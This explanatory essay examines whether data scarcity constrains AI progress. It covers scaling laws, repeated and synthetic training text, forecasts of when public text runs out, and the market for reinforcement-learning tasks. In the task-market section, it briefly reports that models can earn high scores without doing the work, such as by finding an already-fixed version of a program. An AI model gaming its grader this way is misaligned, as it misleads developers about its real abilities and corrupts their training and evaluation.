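Developers use even more text than Hoffmann's rule requires. The rule's ratio of twenty tokens per parameter minimizes only the computing power needed for training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers train small models for much longer because small models are cheaper to run. Kim and colleagues describe ratios of 2,000 tokens per parameter.

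### How much error remains when the text is fixed

Hoffmann and colleagues summarized their results in a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict every next word. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on too little text. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

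Their published numbers for the formula were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, noticed that the numbers implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's other two methods gave about 20. They recovered 240 of the results from the coloured dots in a chart and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

This version agrees with the ratio of 20. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the error worse.

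For Chinchilla, the three terms are 1.817, 0.081 and 0.075, which add up to a loss of about 1.974. Better training could remove only the last two, so the avoidable error is 0.157. Making the model ten times larger while keeping the same text would reduce the second term to 0.037 and leave the third unchanged, so the avoidable error would fall to 0.112, or 71% of what it was. The table compares this strategy with one that divides the extra compute equally between parameters and new text.

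| Compute compared with Chinchilla | Avoidable error left, same text | Avoidable error left, more text too |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 71% | 66% |
| 100 times | 58% | 44% |
| 1,000 times | 53% | 29% |
| Unlimited | 48% | 0% |

A shortage of text hardly matters for the first tenfold increase in compute, but it matters a great deal after a thousandfold increase, which takes a little over four years at the recent pace. If the amount of text stays fixed, even unlimited compute leaves 48% of the avoidable error. A developer with enough new text could reach the same level of error with about 60 times Chinchilla's compute.

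These percentages are approximate, and the formula probably understates how much scarce text holds back large models. Because it adds separate terms for the two shortages, it implies that extra text helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Xu, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), using five model sizes and four amounts of text, and found that extra text helped the larger models more. Several recent formulas therefore link the two terms, as Kaplan's did. In *Skaling* (2026), on one full grid of training runs, such a formula had about a third of the additive formula's error in predicting the loss of larger models, but the two did about equally well on the most distant predictions. If extra text does help larger models more, developers gain more from it as their compute grows.

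### Repeating the same text

The table assumes that a model sees each token once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters, to find out what further passes over the same text are worth. A model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that saw 178 billion different tokens once. They fitted this formula:

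effective tokens = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))],

where U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. Four passes are worth 3.7 passes' worth of new text, and sixteen are worth about 10.5. Gains fade quickly after that, and no amount of repetition is worth more than 16 times the original text.

Repetition also uses a lot of compute. With 100 million tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues got the lowest loss by training a larger model for more passes, which took about 7,000 times the compute of a single well-balanced pass. If developers' compute grew fivefold a year, an increase that large would take about five and a half years. Adding Python code to English text also helped, working about as well as doubling the text, even for tasks that involve no code.

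Too much repetition makes a model worse through overfitting, which means it starts to memorize its training text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. Muennighoff and colleagues saw loss rise in some runs, but their formula can't represent that rise. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds to Hoffmann's formula a penalty that grows with the number of repeats and the size of the model, and shrinks as the amount of text increases.

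Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended spending extra compute mainly on more passes over the data. Based on the new formula, Lovelace and colleagues instead recommend a larger model and fewer passes once compute is plentiful. Lovelace and colleagues tested both approaches on 500 million tokens with the same compute. Their model had 2.2 billion parameters, made three passes, and reached a perplexity of 17.7, which is equivalent to choosing among 17.7 equally likely tokens. The model based on the older formula had 950 million parameters, made seven passes, and reached a perplexity of 19.3.

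### Unlimited compute and a fixed amount of text

Kim and colleagues asked in 2025 how much a developer with unlimited compute could learn from 200 million tokens, about as many as Patel thinks a person encounters by adulthood. With the usual training methods, loss eventually rose as they added parameters or passes over the data. They prevented this with much stronger weight decay, which discourages memorizing by pulling a model's parameters towards zero. Their largest models needed more than 30 times the usual amount.

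Kim and colleagues also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. The best group, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched what the usual methods would achieve with 3.75 times as much text. They estimated that an unlimited number of models of unlimited size would be equivalent to 5.17 times as much text. The 3.75 figure is more reliable, because the 5.17 figure comes from fitting curves to the limits of other curves. A developer doesn't have to run all the models afterwards, because a single small model trained on the output of eight others kept 83% of their advantage.

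More recent experiments report both larger and smaller gains, but they measure them against different starting points.

| Experiment | Different tokens | Method | Compared with | Gain in data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 2025 | 200 million | Five large models averaged | Usual training with repeated text | 3.75 times |
| Xu and colleagues, 2026 | 200–400 million | Hiding random tokens in the input | Strong weight decay | About 1.3 times |
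| Mandal and colleagues, 2026 | 100 million | Many successive models combined | An ordinary public recipe | 12.9 times |

The last of these, *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026), repeatedly saved copies of a 1.8-billion-parameter model during training, trained most copies partly to imitate the one before, and then combined the copies' predictions. A simpler group of eight models, the strongest alternative, had already achieved a tenfold gain over the same ordinary recipe, so the new method's improvement over that group was much smaller than its headline gain. The full procedure made 960 passes over the text and took at least 10^21 operations, about a three-hundredth of the compute that GPT-3 used to learn from 3,000 times as much text.

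Gains in learning from limited data can look larger than they are when the comparison is weak. Several groups had reported that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens, learn much more from limited text than models that predict the next token. Xu and colleagues reproduced this advantage with ordinary weight decay, but it mostly disappeared when they gave both kinds of model strong weight decay. Kim and colleagues report a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency when they trained an existing model further on mathematical text. The average of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6%, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on 73 billion. However, they had also improved the training settings for the smaller dataset, and one of those changes accounted for nearly four of the ten points gained on it.

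If the amount of text developers need doubles every year, a 3.75-fold gain postpones a shortage by about two years and a 12.9-fold gain by nearly four. Each improvement can postpone it only once, so developers would have to keep finding new ones.

### Synthetic text and training on a model's own output

A model can also write new training text. Early experiments, which Kim and colleagues cite, showed that this can fail badly when each new model learns only from the output of the last. One reason is that rare material disappears. If a phrase occurs once in a million tokens and a model writes half a million tokens, there is a 61% chance that the phrase never appears, leaving the next model with no example of it. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse.

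Kim and colleagues avoided it by keeping the real text in the mixture. They trained a model with 300 million parameters, had it generate more text, and trained a new model of the same size on both. The new model had a clearly lower loss than the first. The generated text contains no new facts about the world, so the improvement probably arises because the new model in effect averages its own predictions with the first model's, much as a group of models does. In a later experiment, averaging many models trained this way was no better than averaging many ordinary ones, which fits this explanation.

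Rewriting real documents brings a further gain. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had one model rewrite each of 164,000 web documents up to 32 times in the style of an encyclopedia. A second, small model trained on the real and rewritten text together did as well as it would have with 1.48 times as much real text, and the gain levelled off at about 32 versions. Inserting explanations that connected each part of a document to the next raised the gain to 1.80 times.

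The rewritten versions came to about 3.7 billion tokens but replaced the equivalent of only 96 million real ones, or one for every 39 generated. The model that generated them was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or 75,000 times as many as the small model. Some of the gain may therefore come from knowledge in that larger body of text. Kim and colleagues think this explains only part of the gain, because a student model five times as large gained even more from the same teacher, and other researchers have found that a model can learn from its own rewrites. Still, the experiment is much stronger evidence that a strong model can help train a weak one than that the strongest models can improve by training on text they generate themselves.

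### How much of algorithmic progress was really more data

Cotra greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, and later studies have tried to identify its sources. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) removed individual improvements from a model and measured how much efficiency it lost. They estimate that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch to the transformer, the network design behind current language models. The other was the move from Kaplan's balance of parameters and text to Hoffmann's.

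Both changes save a larger share of the compute in larger training runs. For the second change, Besiroglu's fit implies that balancing parameters and text roughly halves the compute needed to reach the same loss at Gopher's scale. At Grok 4's scale, a developer who followed Kaplan's rule would need about 14 times as much compute as one who balanced the two. The measured efficiency of methods can therefore rise because developers buy more chips, even if no one has a new idea. If compute grew more slowly, this part of algorithmic progress would slow too.

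Saving compute this way requires more text. In the example at Grok 4's scale, the developer who needs a fourteenth of the compute needs about 11 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion. Part of what forecasters counted as better methods was therefore the use of more data, and developers can repeat that gain only while they have more text to add.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large training runs, but suggests that researchers may have looked for methods that work well at large scale because their compute was growing. In that case, they might find different improvements if it stopped growing.

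None of these estimates measures how much better data contributed, as opposed to more data. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* groups data quality with algorithms and training techniques. A February 2026 guide on that list calls algorithmic progress the least understood driver of AI progress. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) likewise uses a single number for progress in algorithms and data. Davidson's view that better data produced a large share of the gains is therefore plausible but unmeasured. Gundlach's estimate ends in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. According to Epoch AI, this training improved results as much as the transformer did on at least some tests.

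### From small experiments to leading models

Small experiments can predict the results of much larger ones, but they can also mislead. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted the best balance between model size and training data from fixed-compute runs of up to 3 × 10^21 operations, and Chinchilla, trained with nearly 200 times as many, confirmed the prediction. Kaplan's experiments were also careful and gave smooth curves, yet developers who extrapolated from them wasted compute on oversized models for two years.

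The experiments with scarce text require a longer extrapolation. In 2025, Kim and colleagues tested their methods on datasets of 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens and found about the same advantage at every size. Llama 3 learned from over 9,000 times as much text as the largest of those datasets. The methods may work as well at that scale, but results across an eightfold range are weak evidence about a dataset thousands of times larger. The experiments are better evidence that the usual methods waste a lot of the information in a text. This makes it less likely that developers will stop making progress as soon as they run out of new text, even if the exact gains turn out to be different.

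The small size of the models also makes it hard to tell what lower loss means for their abilities. Xu and colleagues report that their method raised a model's score on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, from 45% to 55%, but guessing gives 50%. Kim, Mandal and their colleagues found more consistent improvements on other simple tests, but none of these tests is close to research or office work.

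Nearly all of these experiments measure how well a model predicts new text of the kind it was trained on. If the training text leaves out a skill, the test text probably does too, so the model's loss can fall without it learning anything about that skill. The experiments therefore show that more compute can make up, to a point, for having too little text, but they provide almost no evidence on whether it can make up for skills that the text leaves out. They also did not test reinforcement learning, the other main way to turn compute into training data.

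## Estimates of when training text would run out, and what happened

If developers need twice as much text every year, as Hoffmann's rule implied, they will eventually need more than people have written. In 2022, researchers at Epoch AI expected good text to run out before 2026. In 2024, they expected usable text to last until some time between 2026 and 2032.

### The 2022 estimate

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) compared the growth of training datasets with the amount of text available. The largest dataset at the time held about 2 trillion words. Datasets had been doubling in size about every 16 months, while the supply of good text was growing by only 4% or 5% a year.

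The 2022 paper "Will we run out of data?" counted text as good if it had passed a test of usefulness, such as peer review for a scientific paper or upvotes for a web page. It estimated the amount of text in digitized books, scientific papers and public computer code, and assumed that these sources would make up 30% to 50% of a good training set. This gave a total of about 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion. The paper projected that the largest datasets would reach that size in 2024, and almost certainly before 2027. Poorer text, such as ordinary social media posts, would run out between 2030 and 2050.

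They cite an even more pessimistic calculation by Nostalgebraist, who estimated that there was only enough text to train a model 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla. By Hoffmann's rule, that model would need about 2.2 trillion tokens.

Datasets grew as fast as the 2022 paper predicted. In 2024, Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is more than the paper's central estimate of all the good text in existence. But developers had not run out. The estimate assumed that web pages could supply only about half of a good training set, and developers found that they could use far more web text than that.

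### The 2024 estimate

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in a new version of *Will we run out of data?*, started from the web instead of from books and papers. They used the size of Google's index to estimate the number of public pages, and a large public archive called Common Crawl to estimate how much text a page contains:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes a page ÷ 4 bytes a token ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

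Each of these inputs is uncertain, and the number of pages could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Combining the ranges gave a median of 510 trillion tokens.

They then adjusted the stock for quality and repetition. Much of the web is spam or near-duplicate text, and filtering experiments suggested that developers could use only 10% to 40% of it without making their models worse. But a model can learn from the same text several times, which they thought could increase the effective stock up to fivefold. They estimated an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. For example, keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens leaves about 100 trillion, and counting each one three times for repeated training gives about 300 trillion. The estimate is therefore much larger than the amount of distinct text it represents.

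Datasets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens would reach 300 trillion in about three and a half years. The median estimate for when the stock of text would run out was 2028.

Villalobos and colleagues also estimated that closed social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about 1,000 trillion tokens. Using all of it would gravely violate privacy and delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Paying people to write more would not help much either. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

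### Why the date moved from 2024 to 2028

Epoch AI attributes most of the increase in the estimate, from about 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion, to two research findings. The first was that carefully filtered web pages can train a better model than a hand-picked collection of books and papers, which made the estimated stock of good text about five times larger. The second was Muennighoff's result on repeated text, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five. Smaller changes account for the rest.

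When demand grows 2.4-fold a year, a thirtyfold increase in supply delays the shortage by 3.9 years, which is almost exactly how far the estimated date moved. At the 2022 paper's growth rate, the delay would have been about six and a half years, but datasets were growing faster than that.

Both findings were possible because developers had learned to get more out of existing text, not because people had written more. The 2022 paper had listed better methods of extracting good data from poor sources among the ways its forecast could fail, along with the possibility that models might come to need less data. The first estimate was wrong mainly because it assumed that the quality standards of 2022 would not change.

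### How close the largest training runs are to the limit

With 300 trillion tokens and Hoffmann's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the best model has 15 trillion parameters. Training it takes

6 × (1.5 × 10^13 parameters) × (3 × 10^14 tokens) = 2.7 × 10^28 operations.

Villalobos and colleagues give 5 × 10^28 because they expected the effective stock to be closer to 400 trillion tokens by the time developers used it up.

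The largest training runs of 2026 were well below this. A New York Times estimate, published in Italian in Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026), puts the training of GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 operations, about twice the figure for Grok 4. OpenAI has not published the number. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that 100,000 chips ran for 90 to 120 days. Based on the New York Times estimate, each chip would have performed about 10^15 operations a second, which is plausible for a recent Nvidia chip.

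A training run of 2.7 × 10^28 operations would be 27 times larger than Astra's. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, developers will reach that size in about two years, in late 2028. If it grows only 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which the total power of new chips is growing, they will reach it in the spring of 2030. A single building may soon be able to handle a run of that size. A Microsoft site in Wisconsin should be able to perform over 225 training runs of GPT-4's size each month by the end of 2027, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). At that pace, the site would take about six months to perform 2.7 × 10^28 operations.

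Developers may run short of text much sooner if they train smaller models on more of it, as many do because small models are cheaper to run. With a stock of D tokens and r tokens per parameter, the largest possible training run takes 6 × D² / r operations, so using five times as many tokens per parameter cuts that limit to a fifth.

| Tokens per parameter | Largest model | Operations at the limit | Compared with GPT-6 Astra |
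|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 trillion parameters | 2.7 × 10^28 | 27 times |
| 100 | 3 trillion | 5.4 × 10^27 | 5 times |
| 200 | 1.5 trillion | 2.7 × 10^27 | 3 times |
| 2,000 | 150 billion | 2.7 × 10^26 | A quarter |

The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on about 200 tokens per parameter. Villalobos and colleagues thought 100 was a reasonable guess for the largest models, which would make the text run out about a year earlier. Epoch AI calculated that a company trying to maximize its profit might go as high as 2,000, in which case the text would have run out in 2025. At that ratio, a run of Astra's size would have needed almost 600 trillion tokens, so OpenAI presumably chose a much lower ratio or relied heavily on something other than public text.

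Reaching the limit would not end progress in pre-training, because developers could still make their models larger without adding text. Epoch AI estimates that, before the gains level off, this could improve models by as much as up to a hundredfold increase in training with model size and text growing together. A reader of the LessWrong post *The data wall is important* similarly argued that the shortage mainly affects developers who want models that are cheap to run.

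### "Data wall" and "peak data"

The best-known warnings came from people who had worked at OpenAI. Leopold Aschenbrenner described a "data wall" in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that Common Crawl held more than 100 trillion tokens, but that removing duplicates alone cut this to 30 trillion. He concluded that Llama 3 was already using nearly all of the available data, although its 15 trillion training tokens were only half of that total. Without something new, he wrote, models would stop improving however much companies invested.

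Aschenbrenner saw "a very real chance things stall out", but he expected the laboratories to find a way round the shortage of training text. He compared a language model in training to someone who skims a difficult mathematics textbook once. A student, by contrast, reads a few pages, thinks about them, discusses them with friends and tries the exercises until the material makes sense. He thought developers had never tried very hard to make models learn as a student does, because skimming had worked so well, and that they would now spend billions on it.

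Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told an AI conference in December 2024 that pre-training as people knew it would "unquestionably end". According to The Star's *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (2024), he said computing power was growing but data was not, because "we have but one internet". He said the field had reached "peak data", and Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* quotes him calling data the fossil fuel of AI. He expected agents and synthetic data to come next. *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall* notes that his new company had far less money than its rivals and would benefit if investors lost faith in ever larger training runs.

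Much of the difference between these warnings and the estimate of 300 trillion tokens comes from what each side counted. Villalobos and colleagues put Common Crawl at 130 trillion tokens. Keeping a fifth of that leaves 26 trillion, close to Aschenbrenner's 30 trillion. Their estimate of 300 trillion assumes that a developer can collect everything in Google's index, which is about four times the size of Common Crawl, and train on it several times.

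This assumption matters a lot because the limit on compute grows with the square of the amount of text. A developer with only Common Crawl would have about 80 trillion effective tokens, enough for a well-balanced run of at most about 2 × 10^27 operations, or twice as many as Astra. That developer would run short of text in 2027 instead of 2028 or later.

### Power, chips, data and latency

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) estimated how large a training run each of four constraints would allow by 2030: electricity, chips, data and latency. Latency is the unavoidable delay at each step of training while chips calculate and exchange results. Because the steps have to happen in order, this delay limits how many can fit in a run of a few months.

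| Constraint | Largest training run in 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several regions | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data, including images and video | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be possible, and that power would limit them first, followed by chips.

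The researchers ranked data behind power and chips as a limit on training only because they counted images and video. They calculated that all the text on the indexed web would allow a training run of at most 8 × 10^28 operations, less than half the size they thought feasible, so on text alone data would be the first limit reached. They then added about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, counting each image or second as about 22 tokens, which added roughly 400 trillion tokens. But a second of video may not teach a language model as much as 22 tokens of text do. The researchers acknowledged that there was little evidence on how well learning carries over from pictures to language, so the conversion of images and video into tokens is the weakest part of the ranking.

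So far the ranking has held up. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an Epoch AI researcher named You attributes the lack of very large new models to a shortage of chips. A model a hundred times larger than the last would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them to serve users and run experiments. Releasing such a model every two years would require ten times more capacity each year, which he considered unrealistic. His explanation does not involve a shortage of text. A later report, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, also leaves data out of its list of the most credible reasons for a break in the trend, which are investor sentiment or regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research.

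### Progress after 2024

AI improved faster after the warnings than before them. In 2023, a system passing the bar exam was news. By May 2026, AI had solved a mathematics problem that experts had failed to solve for 80 years, according to *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues). AI scores on FrontierMath rose from 2% at the start of 2025 to 94% in September 2026.

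Larger training runs explain only part of this. According to figures in Internazionale, the compute used to train OpenAI's main models rose more than a million-fold between GPT-1 in 2018 and GPT-4 in 2023, or nearly twentyfold a year. From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, it rose about 48-fold in three and a half years, or threefold a year. Growth in training compute therefore slowed sharply while the models' abilities improved more quickly. These are estimates for one company, but an error of a factor of two or three would not change that conclusion.

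Reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks that a program can grade made up much of the difference. The shift began with OpenAI's o1, released in 2024 and trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, describe how this training works, based on interviews with 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that sell such tasks. An RL environment is a setting the model can act in, such as a folder of program code or a copy of a travel website. A task adds an instruction and a grader. The model might have to repair a program so that it passes a set of tests, or build a table in a copy of Excel that matches a reference answer.

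Because training compares successful attempts with failed ones, the model learns nothing from a task if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Buyers therefore want tasks that a model can solve at least 2% or 3% of the time, or about one or two times in 64 attempts. Once the model solves a task about 70% of the time, they may replace that task with a harder one. Tasks thus become less useful as the model improves, whereas developers can train every new model on the same encyclopedia article.

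On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel calls reinforcement learning a kind of synthetic data generation and doubts that models have become much better at learning from few examples. He thinks they have improved mostly because developers have given them more, better and more varied data.

Epoch AI had left synthetic data out of its 2024 ranking because the evidence was mixed, but had estimated how much compute it might take. If a model reasons at length, its answers can be as good as the quick answers of a model trained with ten times as much compute. A developer could therefore train that larger model on the smaller one's careful answers, and Epoch AI calculated that producing them would take about as much compute as the training itself. If this works, developers can make up for missing text by using roughly twice as much compute. The calculation was speculative, but there was a precedent in AlphaGo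 Zero, for which DeepMind used about a hundred times more compute to simulate games than to train the network on them.

### The market for tasks

The people Barber and Denain interviewed mostly put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000, though complex software tasks in rare cases cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a product like Slack, a workplace messaging service, costs about $300,000. Buyers pay four or five times as much for exclusive use.

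The supplier Mechanize estimates that a developer uses about $2,400 of computing on each task in training, so a badly designed task can waste more in computing than it costs to buy. The most common flaw is that the model can earn a high score without doing the work, for example by finding a later version of the program with the bug already fixed. The founder of one company that sells tasks said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. Barber and Denain also report that a founder said only the difficulty of making enough good tasks held back the company's revenue.

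This is direct evidence that developers were short of suitable data, though of a different kind from the text that Villalobos and colleagues had counted. Some of the evidence comes from people who sell this data and gain if others believe it is scarce. But the interviewees at AI laboratories, who would rather pay less for it, raised the same problems with quality.

Spending on these tasks was still small compared with spending on chips. The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. At $1,000 each, that would buy a million tasks, and training on them at Mechanize's rate would cost $2.4 billion in computing. Barber and Denain compare the reported plan with a projection that OpenAI, a larger company at the time, would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and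 development in 2026.

### Where research computing goes

Estimates of when text will run out concern the final training run, the one that produces a finished model. That run accounts for a small share of companies' spending on research computing. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share for three companies, using stock market filings from the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai and an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

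| Company | Research computing, about one year | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, 2024–2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, 2024–2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data and models they never released. Final training runs use chips more fully than experiments do, so they probably account for a larger share of the computing operations than of the spending. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on a rough estimate for one of its video models.

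A shortage of new text limits the other spending much less. Davidson points out in the Forethought analysis that researchers can use the same data in every experiment. A company with plenty of chips and no new text could still test thousands of ideas for learning more from the text it had, or use the chips to generate data. This helps explain how progress could continue while the supply of good text grew by only a few percent a year.

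### Judging the forecast

The 2022 forecast underestimated how much text would be good enough to train on. It is too early to judge the 2024 forecast, because its window runs to 2032 and the largest known training runs probably use well under 300 trillion tokens. A run the size of Astra's needs about 58 trillion tokens by Hoffmann's rule, or fewer if reinforcement learning used part of the compute.

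Villalobos and colleagues forecast only when developers would use up public human text, and they said that running out would not necessarily stop progress. They expected developers to overcome the shortage and named synthetic data as one of the most promising substitutes, noting that it already worked in mathematics, programming and games. Developers have since used it most in mathematics and programming. Success on tasks with gradable answers is weak evidence about how much human text there is, though people sometimes cite the progress of 2025 and 2026 as proof that the worry about data was mistaken.

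The forecast assumed that datasets would keep growing as they had before 2024. If companies instead put most of their additional compute into reinforcement learning, they may reach 2032 without using all the public text, even if the forecast was right about how much there was.

Davidson thinks that progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more good text on the internet, and that scarce data is already reducing the gains from larger pre-training runs. Nobody can observe that alternative 2025, and he doesn't estimate how much faster progress would have been. His view fits the evidence that developers had not used all the available text if the shortage is of good text rather than text in general. A developer with a fixed amount of compute would gain from replacing a trillion tokens of ordinary web pages with expert writing, but not from having another trillion tokens of ordinary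 pages.

In 2024, the leading laboratories were spending far more on computing than on data, and Epoch AI expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. Going by figures for Anthropic and OpenAI, it had not reversed by 2026. This is only moderate evidence that data had not become the main constraint, because part of the spending on chips goes toward producing data.

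## The present case that data is the binding constraint

Most people who now call data the binding constraint worry more about the skills that web text leaves out than about running out of text. They think AI companies lack records of how people do most jobs, and that more chips would not teach a model a job missing from its training data. In the scheme that Davidson credits to Bradley, this is mainly a shortage of coverage.

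### Recording how people work

Will DePue makes the boldest version of the argument in *A Stargate for Data*, whose title refers to OpenAI's data-centre project. DePue, who has worked at OpenAI, thinks pre-training and reinforcement learning are already good enough to automate most of the economy, with physical work about three years behind. He expects the pace of automation to depend on how fast developers can collect data about the software people use, the steps they follow and the unusual cases they know how to handle. Most of this information is in private files or in people's heads. DePue points out that models tend to be weakest where the web has little relevant data. He thinks that with equally good data, they would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at programming.

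That last claim is untested, because programming has another advantage besides plentiful data. A computer can run a program against a set of tests in seconds, while an auditor may find an accounting error a year later or never. More accounting records would not make that feedback faster. Mathematics and programming both have plentiful examples and automatic grading, so we can't tell from rapid progress in those fields which mattered more.

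DePue estimates that developers buy about $7 billion of data a year from outside suppliers. He expects them to spend over $100 billion a year by 2030, which would require spending to nearly double every year. He thinks data become more valuable as models improve. An employer saves little when a model goes from doing 60% of a job to 61%, but when it goes from 99% to 100%, the job no longer needs a person.

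Davidson replies in the Forethought analysis that people could record most jobs quickly. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce over 300 years of experience. At $100,000 a year each, their full wages for that time would total about $33 million. The US government's list of occupations has 867 entries, so recording all of them would cost about $29 billion, less than a third of what DePue expects developers to spend in a single year. Whether 300 years of raw recordings would be enough depends on how efficiently a model learns from them.

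Employers may also refuse to take part, because a company's private knowledge often keeps it ahead of its rivals. In Davidson's example, three companies that supply bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry earns $9. If only two sell, it earns $5, but the third company can take $4 of that because it controls the one thing the AI lacks. The two sellers are left with $1 between them, half of what they earned before. Each company therefore has a reason to hold out, even though all three would gain by selling together and sharing the proceeds equally.

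Davidson isn't sure how realistic this example is. He expects many companies to accept a different deal, in which a developer trains an AI on a company's data for that company's use alone. Once one firm in a competitive industry had such an AI, its rivals would find it hard to do without one. This approach would work, but more slowly than if developers could pool the data.

### Who profits from the claim

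Several people who stress the shortage of data have a financial interest in it. DePue recommends investing in data companies, arguing that by the time AI developers stop needing data, AI will have upended every other business too. Alexandr Wang, who founded the data supplier Scale AI and now leads AI at Meta, said in November 2026 that the remaining gaps were in specialist know-how, pipelines and experiments, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (Huxiu, 2026). Conversely, companies that sell chips and build data centres profit when investors believe computing power matters most.

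Buyers' spending is better evidence than sellers' claims, but it also needs careful interpretation. Mercor, which hires out experts to AI developers, reportedly takes in about $2 billion a year. Davidson notes in the Forethought newsletter that such revenues greatly overstate how much expert work goes into leading models. These revenues include the supplier's margin, work by non-experts, and sales to customers other than AI laboratories.

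### How large the gap in sample efficiency is

Gaps in a model's training data are hard to fill if models can't pick up a new skill from a few examples, as Patel argued in *The data black hole at the center of AI* in June 2026. He wrote that teaching a model each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples, explain their reasoning and draw up grading guides. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student may try a textbook problem once or twice.

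Patel put the overall gap in data between people and leading models at close to a million-fold. He assumed that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 11 hours a day, that is roughly 150 million words, or 200 million tokens, by age 18. For a million-fold gap, a model would have to learn from 200 trillion tokens, which is within his range of tens to hundreds of trillions but well above its lower end.

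The comparison uses the amount of text developers train on, which is more than their models need. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), developers train leading models on up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter as would be optimal, to make them cheaper to run. By Besiroglu's formula, a model with 50 billion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens has about the same loss as one with 200 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion. In that extreme case, the choice of a small model accounts for a factor of 25, and the gap due to the learning method falls from 500,000-fold to a still enormous 20,000-fold.

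One objection to the comparison is that evolution has already done the equivalent of pre-training for us. Patel replied that the human genome takes up only 3 gigabytes, while leading models take up terabytes, so the genome has no room for a trained network. The correct figure for the genome, used in Cotra's genome anchor, is 750 megabytes. Patel suspects that evolution instead found good settings and goals for learning. If he is right, people inherit mainly a learning method that fits in a small file, which gives some hope that researchers could find a comparable one.

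Another objection is that children also learn through their senses. Patel estimated that counting sensory input would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, a model trained on 100 trillion would have seen only a thousand times as much. He replied that blind people and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else. This is good evidence that neither sight nor hearing is essential, but blind people still hear and deaf people still see, so it doesn't follow that a child could learn as well from words alone.

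Larger models also learn more from each example, and the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, compared with perhaps 5 trillion parameters in a leading model. Patel calculated from Hoffmann's formula that even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much text to reach the same loss. With Besiroglu's corrected numbers, it would need about a seventh, so size alone can't close a gap of many thousandfold.

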